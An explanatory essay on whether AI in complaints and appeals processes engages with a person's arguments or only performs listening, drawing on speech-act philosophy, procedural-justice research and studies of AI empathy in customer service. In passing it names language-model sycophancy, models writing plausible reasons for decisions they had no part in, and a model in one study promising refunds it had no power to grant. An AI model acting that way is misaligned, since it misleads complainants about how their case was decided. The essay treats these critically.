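# Does an AI that handles complaints and appeals take up a person's arguments, or only sound as if it does?

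## What it means to take up a grievance

A grievance system is any process that receives and answers complaints, appeals or disputes, such as a shop's returns desk or the appeals unit of a benefits agency. It has to find out whether the organisation made a mistake and, if so, correct it, while handling a large number of cases at a tolerable cost. Organisations now use AI for much of this work, mostly language models, which are programs that are trained on large amounts of text and can write a fluent reply to nearly anything.

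Uptake means understanding a person's specific argument, weighing it on its merits, letting it change the outcome if it is good enough, and answering it. Performed listening is language that signals attention and sympathy while the argument plays no part in the decision. The two can look much the same on paper, because a language model can write a courteous, sympathetic letter whether or not the argument affected the decision.

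In an invented case, a woman claims a monthly benefit until the end of March and starts a job that same month. In June the agency writes that she earned too much in March and must repay $1,840. She is the complainant, the person who brings the complaint, appeal or dispute, and she makes three arguments. The first is that the agency counted her wages in the wrong month, and she attaches a payslip showing that most of the money reached her on 2 April, after her claim had ended. The second is that she reported the job on time by phone, and she gives the call's reference number. The third is that she would lose her flat if she had to repay the money.

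Suppose the agency's rules count wages in the month when the employer pays them. Suppose they also let the agency write off a debt that did not arise from late reporting, and reduce or spread repayments that would make someone lose their home. The payslip is then a decisive argument, meaning one that should change the outcome under the rules that apply. The phone call and the flat are relevant to what the agency should do about any remaining debt.

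### What a speech act needs from its hearer

The word "uptake" comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) drew attention to sentences people use to do something rather than describe something. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet, and it would be odd to call the sentence true or false. A bet can still go wrong, for instance if someone places it on a race after the race is over.

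Austin divided such failures into two kinds. In a misfire, the act does not happen. If a ship's purser conducts a wedding that only the captain may conduct, the couple remain single. An abuse is an act that happens but is hollow, as when a man makes a promise he does not intend to keep. He has still promised.

Sometimes a promise or warning fails because of the hearer. A promise normally needs someone to hear it and take it as a promise, and a speaker hasn't warned an audience that didn't hear the warning or took it for something else. Austin calls what is missing in these cases "uptake", which is the audience's understanding of both the meaning of the words and their force, that is, what the speaker is doing by saying them. He adds that the law takes special precautions to secure uptake, as in the serving of writs and summonses.

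The complainant's letter has the force of an appeal. If a clerk or a program files it as a question about payment plans, or as "feedback", the appeal has failed to get uptake, even if someone read every sentence. Philosophers disagree about whether the letter has then become feedback. On what *Your word against mine* calls the ratification theory, hearers have some power over whether an act succeeds but none over which act it could be. On the rival constitution theory, an utterance that the hearer takes for a different act becomes that act. The paper rejects the constitution theory, partly because it would mean that people exercise normative powers without intending to. If the paper is right, the misfiled letter is a failed appeal and not a successful piece of feedback, and the complainant would presumably agree.

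Austin's notion of uptake is too weak for grievances, though. He distinguished an act from its effects, so ordering a man to do something is different from getting him to obey. Many acts invite a response, but the response is a further act, and the first can succeed without it. An agency that recognises the letter as an appeal and understands what it is about has given full uptake in Austin's sense, even if it then throws the letter away.

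### Anger, and the virtue of giving uptake

The feminist philosopher Marilyn Frye applied the idea to anger in a 1983 essay, "A Note on Anger". She proposed that being angry at someone is somewhat like a speech act, because the angry person claims that some matter lies within their own domain and that others should respect this. Like a speech act, anger can fail. In one of Frye's examples, as *Anger, Communicative Ethics, and Uptake* (2024) retells it, a woman at a garage angrily tells the attendant to stop fiddling with her car, and he calls her a "crazy bitch". This changes the subject from her claim to her sanity. If he had sworn at her and insisted that he was doing nothing wrong, he would have rejected her claim while still treating it as a claim.

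A hearer can politely turn from a person's grievance to the person's feelings. Whitney, in *Anger Gaslighting and Affective Injustice*, quotes Frye's remark that attention turns away from what women are angry about and towards "the project of calming us down", and adds that the hearer need not think the anger mistaken. The hearer can accept that it is justified and still treat it as an obstacle to clear away. One of Whitney's examples is a colleague who is sorry that a sexist joke upset someone but asks whether they can please just move on. Without the mention of the joke, the same reply would be acceptable in many customer service departments. It offers validation, meaning words that affirm a person's feelings or standing, but no concession, meaning an actual change in the claim, the decision or the remedy in response to an argument.

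Nancy Nyquist Potter, a philosopher of psychiatry, treated giving uptake as a virtue, first in a 2000 article, "Giving Uptake", and later in a 2009 book about borderline personality disorder. *Anger, Communicative Ethics, and Uptake* explains that she means virtue in Aristotle's sense: a lasting character trait that leads someone to act well, when the occasion calls for it and from good motives, and that lies between two vices. She has in mind relationships where one party has power over the other, as a clinician has over a patient (or an agency over someone who owes it money). She thinks active listening is not enough, because the clinician has to recognise that the patient is making a claim. A person can also give too much uptake, or give it to the wrong things. A complaints desk that yields to whoever pushes hardest has this fault, and language models are prone to a similar one, sycophancy,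 which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgment.

The same essay discusses whether Potter has simply rediscovered validation. The psychologist Marsha Linehan, who put validation at the centre of her therapy, defines it as communicating to people that their feelings or actions make sense given the rest of their lives, and stresses that this is different from agreeing with them. The essay describes considerable overlap, since it is hard to tell someone that their anger makes sense without acknowledging that they have a claim. That may well be true in therapy, but an official in a benefits office can easily validate the anger and ignore the claim. For example, the official can write "Anyone would be upset by a letter like this" without opening the payslip.

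Potter's reply to a critic shows what she means by uptake. *In the Spirit of Giving Uptake* (Potter, 2003) answers several commentators on an article of hers about self-injury. One of them, Rob Woolfolk, had wished that she would give less uptake to the framers of the DSM-IV, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. She calls the criticism reasonable but declines to follow it, replying that people who are not clinicians should do their research carefully and proceed conservatively before they tear down a house that may not need it. Woolfolk still got uptake, because he could see which of his points she had considered and her reasons for not following it, and he could argue back.

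### Nodding

A complaint can also fail after everyone has understood it. The feminist scholar Sara Ahmed has collected accounts from people who made, or tried to make, formal complaints at universities, which led to her book *Complaint!* (2021). In her essay *Nodding as a Non-Performative* (2019), a student describes telling her head of department about harassment by other students. He nodded and seemed to take it on board, but ten days later she had heard nothing.

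Ahmed calls this kind of nod non-performative, a term she adapts from the philosopher Judith Butler. In *Can't complain*, a Red Pepper interview about the book, she says it covers speech acts that "do not bring into effect what they name". The nod still affects the complainant, who goes away encouraged and stops pushing. One academic compares talking to management to having a spell cast on her that wears off a few hours later.

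The essay collects many such cases. A woman who objected to sexist talk among senior managers got a hearing that she thought was "just to placate me". Human resources told another academic that she really had a case, and the director then told her that others had made similar complaints and that the equality office would be in touch. After that, nobody even acknowledged her emails. Two students had what one of them called a "cosy chat", during which staff wrote down only a line or two, and the atmosphere changed when the students said they were making a formal complaint. Another complainant found that people became less sympathetic the more she insisted on a formal process. Her institution much preferred confidential mediation, which, she pointed out, involves no fact-finding or fault-finding. Red Pepper adds the case of a line manager who never passed on a complaint because doing so would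 have made the manager a complainer too.

Austin's distinction between misfires and abuses helps to sort these cases. The cosy chat looks like a misfire because, without a proper record, there was hardly a formal complaint for anyone to decide. The director's yes looks like an abuse. He recognised the complaint and gave an assurance, but he did not then act as the assurance committed him to act, which Austin's rules also require. This hollow yes may be worse for the complainant than the misfire, since it gives her nothing to appeal against. Research on procedural justice, which concerns how fairly a decision is made rather than what is decided, uses the term "pseudo voice" for inviting people to speak without intending to consider what they say.

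Ahmed's evidence is testimony from one side, much of it from people whose complaints went badly, so it cannot show how often this happens. It does show, in some detail, how the gesture can occur without the process. She also allows that people nod for many reasons, including plain encouragement. Notess, in a doctoral thesis on the philosophy of listening, borrows an idea from Gilbert Ryle that explains why the gesture alone is weak evidence of listening. A person waiting for a train may do a crossword, chat to a stranger or pace up and down. These activities amount to waiting only because the person does them while intending not to miss the train. For Notess, many small acts can likewise be part of listening, provided that a "policy of responsiveness" coordinates them. The head of department could have given the same nod as part of such a policy or as part of a policy of getting the student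 out of his office.

### Four conditions

Put together, these accounts suggest what uptake requires of a grievance system. The conditions apply to each argument separately.

1. The process understands the argument. In the case of the payslip, it registers that most of the wages arrived on 2 April and that the agency counted them in March. "Claimant disputes debt" is too coarse.
2. The process weighs the argument on its merits. It checks the payslip against the rule and the records, and the result depends on what it finds there, however well or badly the complainant writes.
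3. The argument is able to change the outcome. Whoever or whatever does the weighing can alter the debt, or can pass the matter in time to someone who can.
4. The process answers the argument. The complainant learns what became of that particular point, and why.

Austin's uptake covers only the first of these conditions. Ahmed's complainants mostly met people who seemed to understand them well enough, but their complaints failed on the later conditions. The third condition is awkward because it concerns something that may never happen. A bad argument can be fully taken up and change nothing. The condition is met if a good argument would have changed the outcome, and a single letter of refusal can hardly show that.

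An agency can take up a grievance without agreeing with it. As Notess points out, people do say that the boss could not grant the request but at least listened, and the remark makes sense. Suppose the agency replies that the payslip comes from a second employer, that the wages in question reached her bank on 28 March, and that a copy of the record is enclosed. She has lost, but the agency has taken up her grievance. By contrast, suppose a shop automatically refunds $30 to anyone who complains twice. A customer complains twice that a kettle overheats and gets the money, but nobody has considered whether the kettle overheats, and the shop goes on selling it. Plenty of people would still be content with the refund, and it would be priggish to tell them they shouldn't be.

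The conditions also concern what the process does, so they do not depend on whether an AI has experiences. In the first condition, "understands" means only that the process picks out this argument and handles it differently from others that merely sound like it. Austin gives this some support. He distrusted the view that a promise is really an inward, spiritual act which the spoken words only report, because that view gives an excuse to anyone who made a promise without meaning it. Similarly, when an agency writes "We have considered your appeal carefully", what it did with the file matters more than what anyone felt while doing it. But Austin also counts insincerity as a fault, and Potter's virtue is a trait of character that includes having the right reasons. Someone who thinks a person threatened with losing her home is owed another human being's attention is asking for more than the four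 conditions, and may be right to ask. That is a separate demand, because a clerk's boredom or kindness does not settle whether the clerk meets the conditions.

### Where AI sits in the process

AI plays four roles in grievance systems, and one product may combine several. The most visible is the chat agent, which talks to the complainant, asks questions and explains the rules. It may follow the payslip argument but have no power over the debt. The argument can then affect the debt only if the conversation reaches someone who has that power.

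When AI works as a drafter, it writes the reply for an official to check and send. The official may have decided the case before the drafting begins, so the quality of the letter is evidence about the drafter but not much evidence about the decision. Even an official who considered the complaint carefully can send a boilerplate letter.

A summariser condenses the file and a sorter assigns it a category and a queue, but complainants never see this work. If the summary reads "disputes overpayment, cites hardship", even a conscientious official can decide the case without learning that there is a payslip or a call reference. A sorter that labels the letter "payment difficulty" leaves out the dispute altogether, a failure very like Austin's misfire.

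In the last role, AI decides the outcome itself or recommends one that officials normally accept. This is the only role in which the weighing of arguments happens inside the model. If one model summarises the complaint, a person decides and another model writes the letter, there is no single answer to whether "the AI" took up the argument.

### Three replies

Suppose the agency uses AI to draft its letters, and the woman with the $1,840 debt receives one of three replies. The first is warm and could go to anybody:

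> Thank you for getting in touch. We know how stressful a letter like ours can be, and we are sorry for the worry it has caused you. We have looked carefully at everything you sent. Our decision remains the same, but we are here to help. You can find advice about repayments on our website.

This reply could have been worded the same way if she had attached a gas bill instead of a payslip, so it plainly fails the fourth condition. She can't tell from it whether the other three were met, since an official may have studied the payslip and then sent a template.

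The second reply is curt:

> We have moved your wages of 2 April from March to April. You owe $310, not $1,840. A new notice will follow.

The agency could hardly have arrived at the new month and the new sum without using the payslip, though nobody would call this good listening. (The $310 comes from her first week's pay, which did reach her in March.) Her first argument has met all four conditions, and the correction is itself the answer. But uptake can be partial, and here the agency does not answer her points about the phone call and the flat, which still matter a little because $310 is still owed.

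The third reply is the hard case:

> Thank you for setting this out so clearly. You explained that we counted your wages in March, although your payslip shows that most of them reached you on 2 April. You also told us that you reported the job by phone and on time, and gave us the reference for that call. And you are worried that you would lose your flat if you had to repay $1,840, which must be frightening. We have taken each of these points into account. After our review, the amount you owe is still $1,840.

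Every detail is correct. Most people who received this reply would feel that somebody had read their letter. When clerks wrote such replies by hand, they would usually have been right, because a clerk had to read the three points to restate them accurately. A language model can produce the same paragraph in seconds from the complainant's letter alone, with the sum already fixed. The restatement therefore shows at most that some part of the process registered her arguments, possibly only the part that drafted the reply.

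The reply fails the fourth condition because it gives no reason for leaving the wages in March. It doesn't show whether the second and third conditions were met. Perhaps an official checked with the employer, found that the money had gone out in March after all, and forgot to say so, or perhaps nobody opened the attachment. Adding a reason to the reply would not settle which happened, because a model can write a plausible reason for a decision it had no part in. It might help to compare how the agency handles her letter when the attached payslip is dated 28 March instead, but she cannot make that comparison from her single case.

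## Why people can feel heard by a process that ignores them

The woman with the $1,840 debt can judge only from her own letter, but an organisation could ask thousands of complainants whether they felt heard. Many already send a short survey when a case closes. A high score is weak evidence that the process takes up people's arguments. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people think a decision is fairer when they have had a chance to speak, and in one well-known experiment this happened even though speaking could not change anything.

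### The voice effect

The social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began this research with simulated lawsuits. They distinguished control over the verdict from control over the process, by which they meant the presentation of evidence and arguments. Their participants preferred procedures that let them present their own case, and thought them fairer, even when a third party had full control over the verdict. *Procedural Justice*, Bobocel and Gosse's history of the field, describes how Robert Folger later renamed process control "voice", meaning the chance to state one's views to the decision maker. Whether they win or lose, people who have had that chance tend to rate the procedure as fairer and accept the result more readily than people who haven't, which is called the voice effect.

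That people can feel heard by a process that ignores them is one of the better-supported findings in social psychology. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, reviewed evidence on fair procedure from courts, police stops, tax audits and workplaces in North America, Europe and Asia. An apparent difference between laboratory and field results in a pooled analysis of 190 studies was due to a statistical error.

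The wish to speak can be strong enough to upset a court system's plans. In the 1980s, New Jersey tried to relieve its trial courts by requiring people with car-accident claims of up to $15,000 to attend a quick, informal arbitration hearing. According to MacCoun, who worked on the evaluation, cases took longer to finish and more of them ended in a hearing. Before the program, few of these cases had gone to trial and most had been settled privately. The share settled privately fell from 92% to 45% because litigants now had an affordable way to be heard. When researchers asked about their motives, litigants rated telling their side of the story above winning or saving money.

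A later study pooled data from arbitration in federal courts in nine American states, where litigants could reject the arbitrator's award and go to trial. Whether they accepted the award was more closely associated with how fair they thought the procedure had been than with the size of the award (standardised coefficients of .47 and .20). An organisation that wants people to stop contesting its decisions therefore has a practical reason to make its hearings feel fair.

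Whether people use the chance to speak may not affect how fair they find a process. *Action or opportunity*, an experiment with 100 undergraduates, varied the opportunity to speak and also measured whether the students spoke. The opportunity predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but speaking did not. If that holds more widely, a comments box on a complaints form makes the process seem somewhat fairer even to people who leave it blank.

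### Why being asked matters

In Thibaut and Walker's instrumental explanation, people value a chance to speak because it may get them a better result. The woman with the debt wants to send in her payslip because it could cut what she owes. Hildreth, Moore and Blader tested an implication of this by giving everyone in a competition a voice. The participants became more confident of winning, although they could not all win. But this confidence explained only part of the effect of voice on how fair they thought the procedure was.

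Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed the other main explanation, the group-value model, in 1988. In this model, people look to procedures for information about their standing in a group. An official who asks for someone's side of the story treats that person as a member whose views count, and people value that treatment whatever the official decides. Lind and Tyler expected this motive and the instrumental one to operate in the same situation.

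If they are right, voice should matter more to people who feel that they belong. Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke (2004) tested this in *Group belongingness and procedural justice* by having peers include some participants in a group and exclude others. Whether participants had a voice made more difference to those who were included. MacCoun describes a similar pattern among union members in conflict with their supervisors. Members were generally more willing to accept the supervisor's decision when the procedure was fair, but this was not true of those who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and weakly with American society.

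If people valued the chance to speak only as a means to a better result, they would stop valuing it once they learned that the result was already fixed, and a grievance process that ignored them would lose its credibility. If they also value being asked for their views, such a process can give them part of what they want from a hearing without taking up anything they say.

### Heard after the decision

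In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tried to separate the two motives. They gave 179 students a task and a goal for how much work to complete. Some students could give their views before the experimenter set the goal. Others could do so only afterwards, and were told that the goal would not change. The rest could not give their views. Students also received relevant information about the task, irrelevant information or none, which made nine combinations.

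The students who spoke before the goal was final thought the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke only afterward, and then those who had no say. Speaking made the procedure seem fairer even when it could not influence the goal, though it helped more when it might.

The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which checks whether one thing affects another by way of a third. The students had also rated how much control they felt they had. If voice seemed fair only because it gave a sense of control, then among students who felt equally in control, those with a voice should have rated the procedure no higher than those without. Adjusting for feelings of control reduced the effect of voice but did not eliminate it, so the researchers concluded that both motives were at work. This analysis is less reliable than the comparison of averages because a questionnaire measures feelings of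 control imperfectly, and the adjustment can therefore miss some of their influence and make it look like a separate effect of voice.

The students who spoke too late knew that the goal was final. This makes their ratings more striking, but it also means that they did not experience pseudo voice. A work target in a laboratory also matters much less than a debt that threatens someone's home. The students did care about influence, since they gave the highest ratings when they had a real chance of it. But an organisation that saw only the ratings from students who spoke too late could not tell that the hearing had made no difference to the goal.

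### Fabrications of justice

Lind, Kanfer and Earley saw that their result could be misused. They repeated a warning from Ronald Cohen, a scholar of justice, that an authority can stage hearings to make a process look fair, which Cohen called "fabrications of justice". MacCoun traces the worry to Cohen's earlier work on employee participation, where Cohen argued that because employers and employees have conflicting interests, an employer may grant limited participation to win loyalty rather than to learn anything.

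MacCoun tells a story about a judge that closely resembles the experiment. At a settlement conference, lawyers agreed on terms without their clients in the room. The plaintiff's lawyer worried that she would refuse them because she was hoping for a proper hearing. So the judge put on a robe and had her give her account from the witness stand in a courtroom with no audience, and afterwards she agreed to the settlement. The terms may have been good, and she may have been glad of the chance to speak, but the lawyers had settled the terms before she gave her account.

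The sociologist Erving Goffman described this sort of work in a 1952 essay, "On Cooling the Mark Out". He explained that confidence tricksters need to console the victim (the "mark") so that he accepts his loss and goes home quietly. Goffman thought people do the same job in much of ordinary life, for example in the complaint department of a shop. MacCoun also recalls an insurance executive who wanted fewer contested claims, and so asked him and another researcher how to make clients' meetings with claims adjusters more formal. Apparently no one raised the question of whether the adjusters would pay more attention to what the clients said.

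### When voice backfires

People sometimes react worse to a decision after speaking than they would have if nobody had asked for their views. Folger and his colleagues called this the frustration effect. It tends to appear when people have another reason to think the result is wrong, such as their peers also finding it unfair. Because they spoke, they can resent being refused as well as the bad result itself.

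Signs of unfairness do not always spoil the effect of voice. In one experiment in *How do people react to negative procedures?* (2005), the experimenter expressed a bias in favour of another participant, which made reactions worse only among people who had been given no chance to speak. So people do not reliably notice that a hearing is empty, even when they have some reason to distrust whoever is running it.

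De Vries, Jehn and Terwel (2012) looked for the costs of pseudo voice, which they treated as the combination of a chance to speak and a manager who disregards what people say. They surveyed 137 employees at a Dutch healthcare organisation about their chance to influence decisions, how far their manager disregarded their input, how often they spoke up and the level of conflict in their team. Employees with more chance to speak generally spoke up more, but this link was weaker when they perceived more disregard. Those who spoke up less also reported more conflict.

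The study was a survey at one organisation and cannot establish cause and effect. Perceived pseudo voice may silence people, but people who seldom speak may also have little evidence that their manager uses anyone's ideas. The questions covered whether managers used employees' input, but did not directly cover deceit. A manager can fail to use input through overwork or forgetfulness as easily as through bad faith.

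De Vries and colleagues put the same questions to managers, and 14 replied. On a seven-point scale, the managers rated disregard at 2.50 and the employees rated it at 2.08. The researchers inferred that employees were deceived more often than they realised. Fourteen replies and a gap of less than half a point are weak evidence for that, though the managers, interestingly, gave the less flattering answer.

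They expected pseudo voice to work best in one-off decisions, because people who deal with the same manager every week will eventually notice that their suggestions change nothing. They did not test this, but it is plausible, and it would be bad for complainants, since many people appeal against a benefits decision only once in their lives. Ahmed's student discovered that her head of department's nod meant nothing only after ten days of silence. Someone who gets a courteous final refusal may never find out that their arguments were ignored.

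### Whether speakers can tell

People cannot easily tell when nobody is listening to them. Collins (2024), in *From Conversation to Connection*, divides listening into three stages: paying attention, processing what the speaker says, and expressing that one has done both. The speaker sees only the third stage. Listeners therefore have to give visible signs of listening, and Collins (2022) points out in *When listening is spoken* that anyone who can give these signs can do so without listening.

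*Conveying and Detecting Listening During Live Conversation* (Collins, Minson and colleagues, 2023) tested how well speakers can tell whether someone is listening, in five studies with 1,225 participants. In one study, 200 people held 25-minute video chats in pairs. Every five minutes, they privately reported either whether they were listening or whether they thought their partner was. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Listening Gap*, speakers were right 70% of the time, but when a listener admitted to a wandering mind, nearly 80% of speakers thought they had the listener's attention. A speaker who assumed attention at every check would have done better, at about 76%, because Collins and colleagues found that minds wandered 24% of the time.

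Another study put 302 people into five-minute conversations in a room where a screen was showing commercials. One person in each pair had their back to the screen. The other was told to listen, to watch the commercials, or to watch them while pretending to listen. Speakers rated all three kinds of listener about equally attentive, between 5.18 and 5.42 out of 6. When 300 outsiders watched clips and guessed which instructions the listener had received, they were right 37% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from chance.

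The researchers also made it hard for listeners to hear, garbling up to three-quarters of the speaker's words on a video call, and told them all to act like excellent listeners. Ratings of the listener's engagement fell only slightly, from 6.22 out of 7 with clear sound to 6.00 with three-quarters of the words garbled. Speakers began to feel less heard and less cared for only at that highest level of garbling.

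These were conversations between people with little at stake, and someone fighting a debt has more reason to look for signs of neglect. Written complaints also involve no nodding. Collins recommends spoken signs of listening instead, such as paraphrasing, referring back to something the speaker said earlier and asking follow-up questions. Among human beings that is sensible advice, because it is hard to paraphrase a story one has not heard. It offers much less protection when a language model writes the paraphrase. (People may also judge a listener differently when they know it is an AI, which researchers have tested separately.)

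Speakers also make the opposite mistake and underrate how well someone listened when that person disagrees with them. Ren and Schaumberg (2024), in *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening*, ran 11 studies with 3,396 adults. In the first, students gave their views on campus life to an actor trained to make eye contact, nod and say things like "makes sense". They then saw a form, supposedly filled in by the listener, saying that the listener had understood them and either strongly agreed or strongly disagreed. The students thought the listener who disagreed had listened less well, although the actor had behaved the same way in both cases. The researchers argue that people take their own views to be plainly correct and conclude that anyone who remains unconvinced cannot have been paying attention.

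In *Disagreement is often mistaken for bad listening* (Young, 2024), participants recorded their thoughts on a political or social topic and received comments from a supposed reviewer. They rated reviewers who agreed but had clearly not paid close attention as better listeners than reviewers who had paid attention but disagreed. Only one study found that people thought a listener who disagreed had listened well. That listener had expressed respect and interest and explained the disagreement in general terms, which the speakers took as partial agreement.

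This is a problem for any office that has to refuse people. An agency that checks the payslip and refuses the appeal for a good reason may get a low rating for listening, while the shop that automatically refunds $30 gets a high one.

### What a satisfaction score measures

Asking people whether an agency considered their views, rather than whether they were satisfied, may still not show whether it considered them. For *Effects of Procedural and Distributive Justice on Reactions to Pay Raise Decisions*, Folger and Konovsky (1989) surveyed 217 employees at an American factory. The survey included 26 statements about the supervisor's conduct and the chances to question the raise. One was about giving employees an opportunity to express their side, and another was about considering their views. A factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to answer alike, put these two in the same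 group, along with items about the supervisor's honesty. The supervisors who asked for views may also have considered them, but employees mostly had to infer this from how the supervisor behaved. A complainant who never meets the decision maker has even less to infer it from.

The timing of a survey also matters. MacCoun describes research in which people who were choosing a procedure in advance wanted the one that would get them the best result, but afterwards judged it by how well they had been treated. A survey sent out when the case closes reaches people when they are judging by treatment. Explanations can also raise the score. *To justify or excuse?* (2003) pooled 54 samples and found that explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was, especially after a bad result. Excuses worked better than justifications, so people would tend to accept "the regulations left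 us no choice" more readily than "we think this was right". The complainant usually cannot check whether the regulations did leave a choice.

Suppose the benefits agency starts using an AI system to draft its letters, and the share of complainants who say they felt heard rises from 55% to 70%. The officials may have started opening attachments. Or the letters may have become warmer while the attachments stay unopened, or the agency may be writing off more debts to save trouble. The survey result would be 70% in each case, and surveying ten times as many people would make that figure more precise without showing which explanation is right.

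So satisfaction scores cannot show that a process takes up people's arguments. They should not count even as a partial measure, since a change that leads the process to take up more of those arguments can lower the scores. They are still worth collecting, because people have a legitimate interest in courtesy and a sudden fall in the scores may be the first sign that letters have become rude or incomprehensible. Separating the answers of people who won from those of people who lost would at least keep a run of generous refunds from being mistaken for better listening.

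MacCoun suggests studying the links between what people believe about a procedure, the cues it gives them and how it actually reaches its results. A complaints survey would therefore ask about things that someone can check against the file. The agency could ask the woman whether she sent a document, what she thought it proved and whether the reply dealt with it. An auditor could then find out whether anyone opened the payslip before the agency set the debt at $1,840.

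## How people judge AI that listens or decides

A complaints survey is even harder to interpret when AI writes the replies. People judge a reply partly by its wording and partly by who they think wrote it, and with AI these two factors tend to have opposite effects.

### The wording and the label

*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) reports an early experiment that separated the effect of who wrote a reply from the effect of who people thought wrote it. Participants described a complicated situation in their own lives and received a reply from either AI or another person. Some of the AI replies were labelled as human, and some of the human replies were labelled as AI. The AI replies made people feel more heard, but people felt less heard when they believed that AI had written the reply. According to USC (2024), the researchers' university, the two effects roughly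 cancelled out. The AI label had a smaller negative effect on people with a favourable view of AI.

The human writers had no training in emotional support, so AI did not face strong competition. Outside raters also found that AI kept to emotional support, while the human writers gave more practical suggestions, which may do less to make someone feel heard. Emotional support alone suits a person who wants comfort. But the woman with the $1,840 debt needs to know which office can move her wages to April, and a reply could make her feel thoroughly heard without telling her.

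People also rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025). The 556 participants read about other people's experiences and compared replies to them, and they still rated the AI replies higher when they knew who had written each one. But the replies were meant for somebody else, which may have made the AI label easier to overlook.

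*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people in which AI wrote every reply and only the stated author changed. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as human. However, they gave human-labelled replies lower ratings if they suspected, without being told, that AI had helped. So an agency whose officials sign AI-drafted letters may lose the benefit of a human name once complainants suspect that AI helped write them.

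In most of this research, people did not choose who would reply to them, though Rubin and colleagues also found that people consistently chose human interaction over AI. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, made that choice their main question. In the first two of their four studies, participants imagined bad situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. Each time, they chose between a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI", and read a reply that really came from that source. Five undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies, and ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had generated the others. The third study used better human replies, some by crisis responders, and the fourth asked people about their own experiences.

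Participants chose the human deck 57% to 62% of the time, according to Michael Inzlicht's website. Yet they rated the AI replies higher for quality and for making them feel heard. They rated only replies from the deck they had just picked, which weakens the comparison because they might have picked AI mainly for situations where they expected it to do well.

The label penalty is usually explained by the effort that human sympathy takes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* suggests that people value this sympathy partly because the other person gives up time and attention, which a chatbot doesn't. That explanation is hard to square with Wenger and colleagues' finding that participants thought more effort had gone into the AI replies, even though they knew where the replies came from. Perhaps they were rating how careful the text seemed. If so, a complainant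 could likewise take a detailed letter as a sign of effort when nobody had opened the file.

An organisation could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same system depending on whether it asked complainants if they would rather deal with a person or if the reply made them feel heard. Neither answer would show whether the system had considered their arguments. In most of these experiments, nobody was asking for a decision, so there was no argument to consider.

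### When the customer wants something

Companies call their efforts to put things right after a failure "service recovery". Researchers divide it into symbolic recovery, such as an apology or an explanation, and economic recovery, such as a refund. The distinction resembles the one between validation and concession, except that a company can pay a refund without considering anyone's argument.

Customers seem harder to please than people who want sympathy. *The feeling skills gap* (Carrilho, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on AI agents that speak to customers. People thought a company cared less about its customers when AI, rather than a human, responded to a service failure. They were also less satisfied, and a perceived lack of empathy helped to explain why. The difference appeared when the task called for emotional skill but not when it called for analysis.

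The researchers think customers recognise the AI's sympathy as scripted. They attribute this to "parametric reductionism", a term from earlier work for the way AI reduces human experience to a fixed set of variables. Taken literally, the term describes a way the AI could fail to take up a person's arguments, such as by summarising a payslip dated 2 April as "disputes overpayment". But the experiments measured whether customers thought the AI lacked empathy, not whether it lost any part of their complaint, and an AI that seems to lack empathy might still record every detail correctly.

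People also apparently mind dealing with an AI less when it offers a refund than when it offers only an apology. Carrilho and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Zhu and others in which customers were less satisfied with an AI agent than with a human when they received only a symbolic remedy, but equally satisfied when they received an economic one. They also review a study by Van der Goot and others in which a chatbot gave an immediate refund. Telling customers that it was a chatbot did not significantly change how human or socially present it seemed, and they cared more about the help and the money.

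Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When customers know it's AI*, used 18 real complaints about food deliveries in China and Britain. They paired each merchant's actual reply with one from a language model instructed to cover points such as apology, redress and attentiveness. Each of 180 participants rated replies to three complaints, learned who had written each reply, and rated the replies again. Before participants learned who had written the replies, 66% were satisfied with the AI apologies and 55% with the human ones. For redress, the figures were 70% and 58%.

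These scores reflect what the replies offered as well as their style. In the researchers' summary, ten of the 18 AI replies offer a refund, against two of the merchants' replies. When a customer complained of vomiting after a meal, the merchant referred them to a hotline, while the model offered an investigation, a refund and medical compensation. Several merchants denied the problem or made excuses. The model had no money to lose by offering refunds, and no customer in the experiment would find out whether one was paid. In a real complaints department, a model without authority over refunds could still get a high rating by promising them.

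Hao and colleagues conclude that customers find an AI's sympathy inauthentic once they know it comes from an AI, especially when emotions are strong. Their data support this only modestly. People rated eight aspects of the replies, and disclosure significantly changed the AI replies' scores on only one, procedural justice. With eight tests, one such result could easily be due to chance. Disclosure changed the human replies' scores on four aspects, including apology, and satisfaction with those replies generally rose. In this experiment, then, disclosure mostly raised ratings of the human replies rather than lowering ratings of the AI ones. Human replies would come out ahead either way, but if this pattern is common, a company may lose little by admitting that AI wrote its letters.

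*Chatbot or Human?* reports four preregistered studies of complaint handling. In the first, 200 university participants still preferred a human agent after a chatbot had resolved their issue. Faster responses made chatbots more acceptable to 75 professionals and 300 online consumers. A further 160 students preferred an early transfer to a human, at the customer's request, to one that came late or only after the customer had become frustrated. That preference makes practical sense if the chatbot cannot change the outcome, because an early transfer gets the customer to someone who perhaps can before they have to tell the whole story twice.

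Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from whether people knew who wrote the replies, and AI does best when readers aren't told. Results also depend on whether people wanted more than words. A kind reply can be enough for someone describing a bereavement to a stranger, but a customer with a spoiled dinner may see it as a substitute for a refund. The AI's disadvantage seems to shrink once the customer gets the refund. It also matters which humans the AI is compared with, since undergraduates, crisis responders and defensive restaurant owners set very different standards. Zhu's comparison of remedies is the most direct evidence about refunds, and the rest of this explanation relies on comparing studies that differ in many ways at once.

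If this is roughly right, the cheapest way for a shop to get customers to accept AI is to let the AI pay small refunds quickly. The shop that gives $30 to anyone who complains twice about a kettle already does this.

### A day in robot court

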